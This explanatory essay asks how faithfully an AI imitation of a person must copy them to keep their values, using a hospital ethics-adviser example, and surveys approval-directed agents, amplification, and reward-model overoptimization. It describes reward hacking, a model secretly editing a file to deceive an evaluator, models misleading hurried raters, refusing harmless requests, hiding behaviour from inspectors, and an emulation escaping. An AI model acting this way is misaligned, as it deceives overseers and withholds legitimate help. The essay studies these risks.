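# How Faithful an Imitation of a Person Must Be to Preserve That Person's Values

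## What it means to imitate a person and keep their values

An imitation of a person is a system built to reproduce what that person does, judges or thinks. A chatbot that writes in the style of a dead novelist is a modest example, and a computer model of a particular human brain would be an extreme one. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act on the values people intend, but nobody has managed to write down a decent person's values as instructions for a machine. Imitation interests these researchers because a machine that acted as a decent person does might not need such instructions.

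Real imitations are inexact, though. How closely must an imitation match a person, and in which respects, before people can rely on it to act on that person's values in situations unlike the ones it learned from?

### Ana's rulings

Suppose Ana advises a hospital on ethics. When doctors and a family disagree about a patient, she reads the file, talks to both sides and writes a ruling with her reasons. She leaves after two years, and the hospital trains an AI system on her rulings to take over the work. Ana is the demonstrator, the person who supplies the behaviour, and the AI system is the imitator, which learns to predict and reproduce it. Other hospitals want the system too, and soon several thousand copies are running.

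Ana often handled disputes in which a patient who could no longer speak had refused certain treatments in an advance directive, a document signed ahead of time, and the family wanted the treatment anyway. She sided with the directive every time. Now the system gets a case without precedent. Ten years ago, a man with an incurable lung disease signed a directive refusing a ventilator because he did not want to die slowly on a machine. Last month, a drug came out that cures most such patients after three weeks of ventilation. He cannot speak, and the directive is still legally valid.

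Suppose Ana would have overridden the directive. She followed directives because she cared about what patients wanted, and this man almost certainly wants the three weeks. She hints at this motive in some of her written reasons, but in all her cases the document matched the patient's wishes, so "follow the document" and "follow the patient's wishes" fit her verdicts equally well.

A person's values are what they would choose and endorse on reflection, including in situations they have never faced. Ana's values therefore cover the case of the man with the lung disease, although she never saw his file. If she wrote one harsh ruling at the end of an eleven-hour day and would not endorse it on rereading, that ruling is part of her behaviour but does not reflect her values.

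A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an imitation learned from and those it later faces. The new drug is one example, and the use of thousands of copies is another that is easier to overlook. Ana ruled on one case at a time, among colleagues who could argue with her. A mistake of hers hurt one patient, but a mistake shared by every copy hurts every patient of that kind at once. Lawyers and administrators would also learn which phrases sway the system and write their files accordingly, which nobody had much reason to do with Ana.

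A similar idea is already under discussion in medicine. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use data about the whole population to infer what an incapacitated patient would choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a personalised successor, a language model further trained on the patient's own data. Its proponents liken it to a "digital psychological twin" that encodes the patient's preferences and values. This model would stand in for the patient, while Ana's system stands in for the adviser, but both must use a record of what someone said and did to infer what they would want in a case the record does not cover.

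### Training by prediction and training by reward

Engineers could train Ana's system in two ways. One is training by prediction, in which the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make the token that actually came next more probable. Ana's system would read a case file and learn to predict the ruling she wrote.

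In training by reward, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the common version that uses human feedback, annotators compare two candidate answers and mark the better one (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026).

Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through both kinds of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually first train a "base model" on a very large and varied body of data, then refine it with both smaller specialised datasets and rewards.

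If the goal is to copy Ana, the choice of training method matters. Prediction trains the model to give the answer Ana would have given, even where a grader would have preferred another. Reward trains it to give whatever answer the graders like, so a ruling that flatters them can score higher than the one Ana would have written. Neither method, in its ordinary form, checks why the model gives its answer. *Who Put the I in AI?* makes this point about human feedback, where annotators see the model's answers but never its internal states, and the same is true of prediction.

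A model trained on one person's writing picks up mostly a voice and some opinions, according to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the personalised predictor. The training shifts the model's probabilities toward the person's tone, vocabulary, recurring phrases and common views, so far as these occur in the data. The evidence for the predictor is a little stronger than this suggests. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, an earlier article in favour of the idea, cites a model that Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It gave answers convincingly like Dennett's own to questions that were not in its training data, which it could not have done by imitating his voice alone. But Dennett had a long published record, so the questions were only mildly new to the model,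 and the article acknowledges that such studies concern style and argument, not anyone's treatment preferences.

### Same outputs, different workings

Two systems can give the same answers but work quite differently inside. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom formalized this in a 2008 roadmap on brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Let a system have a state x(t) at time t. It takes inputs I, moves to its next state by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It *simulates* the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs, whatever F and G are. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it passes through the same inner steps. An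 emulation of Ana would therefore reproduce the workings of her brain as well as its outputs.

Even the weaker definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Three neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two systems that began almost alike behave very differently, and a brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a copy that stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. That seems the right standard for Ana as well. She might write two different rulings on the same difficult file on two different mornings, so a copy that differs from her no more than she herself varies has not lost anything of hers.

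Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, class a language model that learns from a person's diary as a simulation, not an emulation. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but they expect it to fail in new situations because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

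This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it is more convincing about memories than about values. Two years of rulings certainly do not determine the state of Ana's brain. But her values may take much less information to describe than her brain does, and reasoned rulings probably reveal more about an adviser's values than a diary reveals about a forgotten afternoon at the age of six. A text-trained copy could therefore get her childhood wrong and still rule as she would on the man with the lung disease, though the diary example does not settle whether it would.

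### Marr's levels and the three grains

The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) is a classic source for the idea that one job allows several methods. It uses the example of a supermarket cash register. The top level of explanation covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Those expectations define addition. The next level covers how the register adds, meaning the notation for the numbers and the procedure that combines them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The lowest level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as an electronic register.

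Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so that a choice at one leaves much open at the others. His earlier paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A digital computer does this serially with one algorithm, and a laser with photographic plates does it in parallel with another.

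A shopper has no reason to care which method a cash register uses, as long as every method gives the right sum. But different algorithms, Marr observed, "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He used such differences as evidence about which algorithm the brain uses. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised two algorithms for the same computation, judging depth from a pair of images, and experiments on human perception were the main reason they concluded that the brain did not use the first.

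Language models show the same thing. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often than "29". Someone who had tried only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that the model could count. Ana's hospital could make a similar mistake if it has tested its system only on cases where the directive and the patient agree.

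The grain of an imitation is the level at which it must match the person. A system that imitates Ana at the behavioural grain copies her rulings, so given the same file it reaches the same verdict and writes much the same text. The hospital already has the data for this, at least for the kinds of case she saw.

An imitation at the cognitive grain copies how Ana reaches a ruling, including the concepts she uses to sort cases, the questions she asks a family, the kinds of argument that change her mind, and what she learns when a ruling turns out badly. The copy would ask what the man's directive was meant to achieve, because Ana would. Her reasoning is hard to copy because her written reasons are only a partial record of it, and perhaps a tidied one.

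A more detailed imitation copies more of Ana, including traits she would disown. An imitation at the neural level, for example, copies the structure and activity of her brain. It would reproduce her reasoning without anyone having to understand it, along with her tiredness at the end of a long day and any prejudice she had never noticed.

The grains resemble Marr's levels but don't match them exactly. Marr's top level includes the reason a computation is the right one, which a list of verdicts leaves out. The copy needs that reason in the ventilator case.

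### Ruling alike, valuing alike, doing no harm

Suppose the hospital tests the copy on a hundred old files and it agrees with Ana on every one. That is good evidence that the copy rules as Ana would on similar files, but it doesn't settle whether the copy cares about what Ana cares about. "Cares" need not imply feeling here; it can mean that the system keeps pursuing the same ends when it has no ruling of hers to follow and nobody is grading it. A system that has only learned to obey documents would match Ana on the hundred files but get the case of the man with the lung disease wrong. The same might be true of a system with an unrelated aim that rules like Ana only because doing so keeps it in use.

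A copy can also share Ana's values and still make different decisions. If it knew more about drug trials than she does, it would sometimes rule against her, and she would thank it for doing so. A copy with poorer judgment would make mistakes she would not have made.

Harmlessness doesn't require Ana's judgment or her values. A system that sent every unfamiliar file back to a human committee would do little damage without either. A copy with both would not necessarily be safe. Ana was good at advising one hospital, but nobody found out how she would behave with authority over several thousand.

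The most demanding behavioural test in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap is a personalised Turing test, which a copy passes if people who know the original cannot tell its answers from the person's. The document-obeying system might well pass if Ana's old colleagues were the judges, since they would think to ask about the cases they remember.

The roadmap distinguishes filling a person's role from having the same kind of conscious experience and from being a continuation of the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom write that it is not obvious how these relate, and they leave all three unexamined. Zanichelli and colleagues also set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that practitioners of biostasis, who preserve bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, disagree about whether an emulation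 would count as reviving anyone. Asking the emulation will not settle this because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful emulation of someone keen on the idea would by definition still be keen on it.

Ana's patients do not need to know whether a copy of her is conscious or is the same person as Ana. A copy with no conscious experience could still override the directive for her reasons. Ana herself might hold quite different values in twenty years, though she would still be conscious and the same woman.

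An exact copy of Ana would at least start out with her values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, granted this in 2018 while criticising a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He added that it was not obvious to him how fast alignment degrades as the imitation becomes less exact.

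## Proposals to align AI by imitating overseers or approvers

The proposal that Yudkowsky criticised in 2018 grew out of simpler ones, in which an AI system copies what a person does or would approve of. An error that hardly matters when the system copies actions may matter a great deal when it copies judgments.

### Copying what people do

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, described the simplest version in a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. He imagined a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer. Researchers show them images, videos and sound recordings and let them respond at the keyboard. A learning algorithm then considers many policies, rules for turning everything seen so far into the next keystroke, and picks the most probable one given the record. Once the researchers are satisfied, they stop the learning and run many fast copies of the result. Cohen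 hoped these copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Cohen assumed unlimited computation and a set of candidate policies that included the household's true one, so with enough data the imitation would be close to exact. In the discussion under the post, he argued that it might not need to be. He thought that modelling a person as indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, and that small or moderate errors about values did not seem world-ending, especially while operators kept control of the system.

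One commenter objected that imitations accurate enough to be safe are a much smaller target than human-level AI. An AI that pursues a goal can model people as roughly as the task allows. An imitator has to capture their values, strategic reasoning, and every irrelevant quirk, because nobody knows which details are safe to drop. Dangerous systems might well arrive first as a result. Cohen conceded this for tasks like chess and driving, but he thought taking over the world would require a good model of how people reason.

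Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few who did would accept its extinction, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of anyone. This argument addresses only harmlessness, and a copy of Ana that obeys every document would easily be harmless in this sense. The argument also relies on the system continuing to imitate well in positions of power that no demonstrator has held.

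Christiano had earlier argued against direct copying in *Against mimicry*. An imitator whose abilities differ from the demonstrator's may be unable to match the demonstrator, and then the nearest match can be the wrong one. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds on 95% of tries and knocks them over on the rest. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. Slow stacking never matches what the person did, while knocking the blocks over matches it 5% of the time. Training the robot to match the person will therefore teach it to fail, even though the person wants it to stack the blocks successfully, if slowly.

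The person could instead demonstrate only what the robot can copy, which Christiano calls "meeting halfway". He suggests in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that researchers already do this implicitly when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can manage. This works for blocks, but an adviser who simplified her rulings until a weak system could copy them might leave out the judgment that the ventilator case requires.

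A prediction can also be reasonable and still not good enough. Yudkowsky (2015) made this point in a discussion with Christiano about an AI that acts on predictions of a person's orders instead of the orders themselves. In his example, the person can look into ten barrels but the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" at the tenth, which holds white ones. The prediction is sensible given the data, but to the person it is an obvious blunder. Ana's old cases could mislead an imitator in the same way. Yudkowsky also worried about rare actions. If a person raises a vital objection about once in a hundred rounds, an imitator that always gives the most likely reply will be right about 99% of the time but will never object.

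### Doing what an approver would rate highest

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes imitating a person's judgments instead of the person's actions. An approver is a person who rates an AI's actions, or a model trained to predict those ratings. For each possible action, Christiano's AI, Arthur, estimates the rating that the approver, Hugh, would give after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to actually rate most actions. In one version, Arthur keeps a model of Hugh's ratings, acts on the model's best guess, and updates the model whenever Hugh types in a rating for something Arthur did or could have done.

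Approval-direction avoids the problem with the block-stacking robot, since Hugh would rate slow stacking above knocking the pile over. But Arthur takes only actions that look good to both it and Hugh. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. To address this, Christiano proposes that Arthur predict what Hugh would approve of if he had hours for each decision, powerful computers and many assistants.

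Arthur's caution also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate driving onto a bridge that collapses far lower than being needlessly cautious.

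Christiano expected errors in Arthur's model of Hugh to be fairly harmless. If an apathetic Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly and somebody would soon notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide it. He wrote elsewhere that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of it killing them.

That argument is convincing for ratings that are slightly wrong everywhere, but less convincing for ratings that are badly wrong in a few places. Arthur picks the highest-rated of many actions, so if Hugh overrates a harmful action because he does not understand it, Arthur will tend to choose it. Christiano recognized this problem and suggested that each of Arthur's internal steps should also be one that Hugh would approve of, so that Arthur never searches for Hugh's mistakes. He thought the most important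 open question was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour somewhere inside it.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes returned to the idea in 2026 in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's method for building such agents. Following Abram Demski, Byrnes distinguishes an AI that maximizes the ratings it will eventually receive from one that tests each plan against the rater's present judgment. The first gains by deceiving or brainwashing the rater, but the second does not, because the rater's present judgment would be to reject a plan to brainwash him.

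But Hugh cannot inspect billions of plans written in an AI's internal terms. Engineers would need a learned substitute for him, and Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from Hugh's. The substitute would also be limited to Hugh's knowledge, so it could not evaluate a plan in a science he never learned. Byrnes thinks people sometimes manage something similar, as when a man who admires an honest friend will not trick that friend into thinking him honest, but Byrnes has no method for building this into a machine. A commenter added that if the imagined approval drifts from what is good, no feedback corrects it.

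### Amplification and distillation

Christiano proposes to address the approver's limited ability by having a person work with many AI helpers (amplification), training a new AI to imitate the whole group (distillation), and repeating both steps. Suppose Ana has the ventilator file and several AI assistants. She asks one what the man feared when he signed the directive, another how patients fare after three weeks on a ventilator, and a third what the law permits, then combines their answers into a ruling. Engineers train a new system to give the group's ruling directly. Ana next works with copies of that system, which can handle harder subquestions, and the engineers train another system to imitate this stronger group.

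Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training procedure with four processes running side by side:

1. A person answers sample questions with the AI's help, and the researchers record each subquestion the person asks and the final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict the person's decisions.
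3. That second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the AI's help.
4. The AI learns to predict those answers.

At first the AI's answers to subquestions are useless, but the person can answer some easy questions alone. The AI imitates those answers, and the person can then use the AI to help answer slightly harder questions. If all goes well, the AI ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

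Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned to solve them almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while learning the solutions directly took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, and every question had a checkable answer. The experiments show that the loop can be stable, but not whether people can break real questions down in this way, let alone whether anyone's values would survive the repeated copying.

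There are two imitations here, one of the person's choices and one of the group's answers, and errors in either carry into the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person working with the current model also inspects it from time to time as it trains.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky wrote his objections in March 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point. Yudkowsky first doubted that a group of good people would form a good system. He pictured people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, without anyone seeing the whole task. Such a bureaucracy might come to use mathematics that no member understood. The members' decency would not help then, because none of them could tell whether the mathematics served a good end or a bad one.

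Christiano agreed that a system built from good parts is not guaranteed to be good, but he thought particular optimization pressures produce misalignment. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization, meaning roughly that they do not search for outcomes people would reject. He would then repeatedly combine them in a way that adds ability without adding any such search.

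Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation, which, unlike training an AI to maximize a person's approval, would preserve that person's alignment properties. He explained the advantage with what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Engineers who want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can run a candidate and confirm that it solves the cube (X), but they cannot easily confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training on X alone therefore leaves room for hidden behavior. An exact copy of a decent programmer would avoid this problem because the programmer would not have added such behavior.

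Once the imitation is inexact, Yudkowsky argued, the protection depends on the kind of error. He considered three:

- The copy's outputs are close to the person's by some numerical measure of distance. He expected the protection to vanish quickly against a clever adversary. A ruling can differ from Ana's by one word, and the word can be "not".
- The copy behaves exactly like Christiano but "5 IQ points dumber", and everyone knows for sure that it differs in no other way. Here he thought the protection would hold up well.
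- The copy passes a Turing test, so a human judge cannot tell it from a person. This gives no protection against any harm that a human judge would fail to notice.

He also thought that exact imitation would be enormously difficult. Playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar could not tell the difference is harder than beating him. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but still needs pencil and paper to imitate one. A system that could imitate people exactly would therefore probably be smarter than they are, and somebody would have to make it safe before using it.

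One possible safeguard is to train many predictors and discard those that fail when researchers compare them with real people. Yudkowsky estimated how many comparisons this would take. If a bad predictor assigns only a millionth of its probability to sabotage, the evidence against it after a million comparisons is only about 2.7 to 1, and reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. Each comparison takes a day of someone's thinking. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, although by then he had, for other reasons, grown pessimistic about training a large collection of predictors.

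Christiano accepted much of the criticism, but he considered perfect imitation implausible and did not rely on it. He hoped to catch anything extra hidden in the imitators through informed oversight and worst-case training. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer, produced by the previous rounds of amplification, examines a weaker AI's actions. It has some view into the weaker AI's reasoning, perhaps because the two share internal connections. In worst-case training, researchers look for situations in which the AI is especially likely to behave badly, or try to rule out bad behaviour by proof or by understanding how the AI works. Christiano said that with both methods, the imitators could "mess up all over the place" and still be aligned. If convinced that either was impossible, he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed.

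So Christiano moved most of the burden from fidelity to inspection. Yudkowsky replied that even a rough imitation of a group of thinking people might take an AI powerful enough to slip things past its inspectors. He ended with the conditions under which he would take a serious interest in the scheme. Let D be the degree of imperfection that the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of a group made up of D-imitations. He would have to believe that:

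- researchers can get AIs able to learn both before other, unaligned AIs end the world;
- both reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy, despite the imperfection;
- groups of them are capable enough to perform a "pivotal act", roughly one large enough to remove the danger from other AI, and the members' alignment governs what the group does;
- researchers can either trust a single AI of that power to do the imitating, or get trustworthy imitations out of untrusted AIs, using perhaps a hundred vetted people and a slowdown nearer 20-fold than a millionfold.

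Neither man said how large D could be before the second condition failed.

In a later comment, a reader who had debated the matter with Christiano suggested that Christiano might not need the second condition. It could be enough to train competent assistants that avoid catastrophes and are corrigible, meaning open to correction by the people they serve. The two had discussed a thought experiment in which humans try their hardest to be such assistants to aliens. Christiano believed the aliens could train us to be useful without disaster. The commenter at first thought we would get countless details of alien life wrong, but later found the idea more plausible because there are few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognise.

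This allows the imitation to be quite imperfect if corrigibility is a broad target, so that a roughly corrigible system stays corrigible as engineers retrain it. If the target is narrow, the commenter expected distillation to lose corrigibility. Even a corrigible copy of Ana could hand every hard case to a committee and keep very little of what she valued.

### Reward models as imitated approvers

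Imitated approvers are already common. Engineers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often score its answers with a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model imitates its approvers at the level of behaviour, learning from their choices alone.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. A language model can give three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature, and the rare third answer has enough of that feature to score highest. If the feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, for example, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

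The usual training formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ means harder optimization. Before training, the average quality is 0.74. At λ = 0.1 it rises to 0.82, because the best answer gains most of the probability. At λ = 0.02 the third answer has 86% of the probability, and average quality falls to 0.47. The average score rises throughout, from 0.45 to 0.53 to 0.63, so someone who looked only at the reward model's scores would see steady progress.

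*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same pattern in real language models. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

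They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. Gao and his coauthors tracked how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the KL divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution predicts samples from another. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

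R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the answers are worse than with no optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

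Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. A KL divergence penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the trade-off, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

If a proxy approver's score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but would not peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy that learned "longer is better" would be right until optimization produced answers far longer than any in that data. Optimization itself creates this distribution shift, which explains why an imitated approver can do well on held-out ratings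 and then fail when used as an optimization target.

Later work found the same curve in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can start before training has gone through the data once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers among those that reward models score highly but people do not like.

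With cruder rewards, a model's reward can rise much more than its performance. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Other models in the study learned to refuse harmless requests because refusing was safer under their reward. The study also found that training reinforced bad behaviour beyond the weaknesses already present.

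More data makes an imitated approver safer to optimize against, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reachable by optimizing against each proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

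Aouad and colleagues derive the pattern from a simple model in which the quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the quality of the best of N answers grows only as √(2 log N). The permitted KL divergence limits the gain in the same way, so engineers should let it grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well. With either formula, returns diminish steeply, at least when the extra data are more comparisons of the same kind.

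### Values inherited from the underlying model

Engineers usually build a reward model from an already trained language model, and some of that model's leanings persist. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one pair of reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

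Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma reward models did, while Gemma reward models favoured words about relationships. This difference held across 54 wordings. The underlying language models showed the same split before they became reward models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In a separate series of runs, largely removing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

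One-word answers are a limited measure of values, and the models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves were small. Still, the comparison is well controlled, and it bears directly on how faithful an imitated approver is, because the base model settled questions that the approver's ratings left open. If Ana rated a few thousand rulings, a reward model trained on her ratings would reflect partly her values and partly whatever the base model had absorbed from its text.

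### An approver's false beliefs

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's labels as the truth and pointed out that real labels can also differ from what people want. Copying the approver more accurately does not correct such errors, because the approver made them.

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so the raters approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects similar cases with language models. In one, a model secretly edited a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. In another, models led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

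Lang and Forré express this as a formula. They describe the AI's behaviour as a set of features, each with a strength, and the approver assigns a value to each feature. The true worth of the behaviour is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its value. The rating is the same sum, calculated with the strengths the approver *believes* are there. If "ball grasped" has a value of 1, an AI that only appears to grasp the ball, by holding its hand in front of it, gets a rating of 1 for behaviour worth 0. The approver's values are fine, but their belief about what happened is wrong. A perfect imitation of the approver would also give a rating of 1, so an AI trained against it would learn to hold its hand in front of the ball.

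They propose modeling the rater's beliefs as well as the ratings. If researchers know that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the rating to grasping and train the robot to do that. Some ambiguity may remain. If a rater always believes that "grasped" and "lifted" occur together, and to the same degree, the ratings reveal only the combined value of the two, so researchers cannot infer the value of grasping a ball without lifting it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to distinguish every combination of features that can occur.

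The method requires researchers to know what the approver believed, but in practice they can know this only roughly. Lang and Forré show that a looser model is enough if it is flexible enough to represent the approver's real values and beliefs, and they suggest building one from the internal representations of large language models. They have not yet tested this experimentally.

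## Whether an exact copy is enough, and whether it is needed

Unlike a reward model, an exact copy of a whole person would have that person's reasons, memories and concerns as well as their mistakes. Suppose engineers could scan Ana's brain and run a perfect emulation of it on a computer, which nobody can do yet. If the emulation might still stop acting on her values, fidelity alone is not enough. Exact fidelity is also unnecessary if the hospital could safely give her work to something quite unlike her.

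### Weak and strong sufficiency

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) treats the brain scan as proof that a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one. A fast emulation of Wyeth would still want to protect his family, prevent human extinction and learn whether P = NP, a famous question in computer science. He also believes it would feel attached to the original Wyeth.

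He defines *weak upload sufficiency* as the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts purely on what the original wanted before the scan.

Wyeth is confident of the weak claim. He expects that an emulation that became more powerful than everyone else would protect its original and try to stop any successor it built from harming her, as long as the emulation was comfortable and secure. He allows that bad treatment could change this, for instance if somebody tortured the emulation or ran it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. He thinks the strong claim holds approximately for some people but not for all.

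Wyeth's evidence is mostly how he feels about his own past and future selves. That is reasonable evidence about a copy of him, which would begin with the same feelings, but much weaker evidence about other people. The weak claim is also not enough for Ana's hospital, since a copy could be devoted to Ana and still make bad decisions about patients. It also gives other people no protection if the original is dangerous. A commenter on Wyeth's post described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and a faithful copy of him would be just as amoral.

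Wyeth mentions another way the bond could fail. An emulation that had to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take back the original's life, which it would remember as its own. The hospital's plan looks uncomfortably similar, since several thousand copies would each remember Ana's home and friends but wake up to a queue of case files. A system trained only on her rulings would have no such memories, so the more faithful copy is riskier in this respect.

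### Values that refer to oneself

Some of Ana's values do not refer to her. For example, she wants patients to get the treatment they would want, whoever is advising them. She also wants to survive and to finish the book she is writing, and these values do refer to her. Philosophers call values of this second kind indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them.

Just after the scan, Ana and her copy both think "I want to survive", and each means herself. If there is only one salary and one unfinished book, what they want conflicts, even though their brains are identical.

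Wyeth suspects that how well copying works for a person depends largely on how indexical their values are. He expects indexical values to be common, because a mind that is part of the world has to reason about itself, and so its goals will be partly about itself. For example, he wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be content for someone else to solve them.

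An emulation can pursue goals like this only if it comes to use "I" to mean itself, which Wyeth calls re-centering. But an emulation that is supposed to serve the original must keep treating *her* survival as the one that matters. More accurate copying cannot determine which of these happens, because the copy is already exact.

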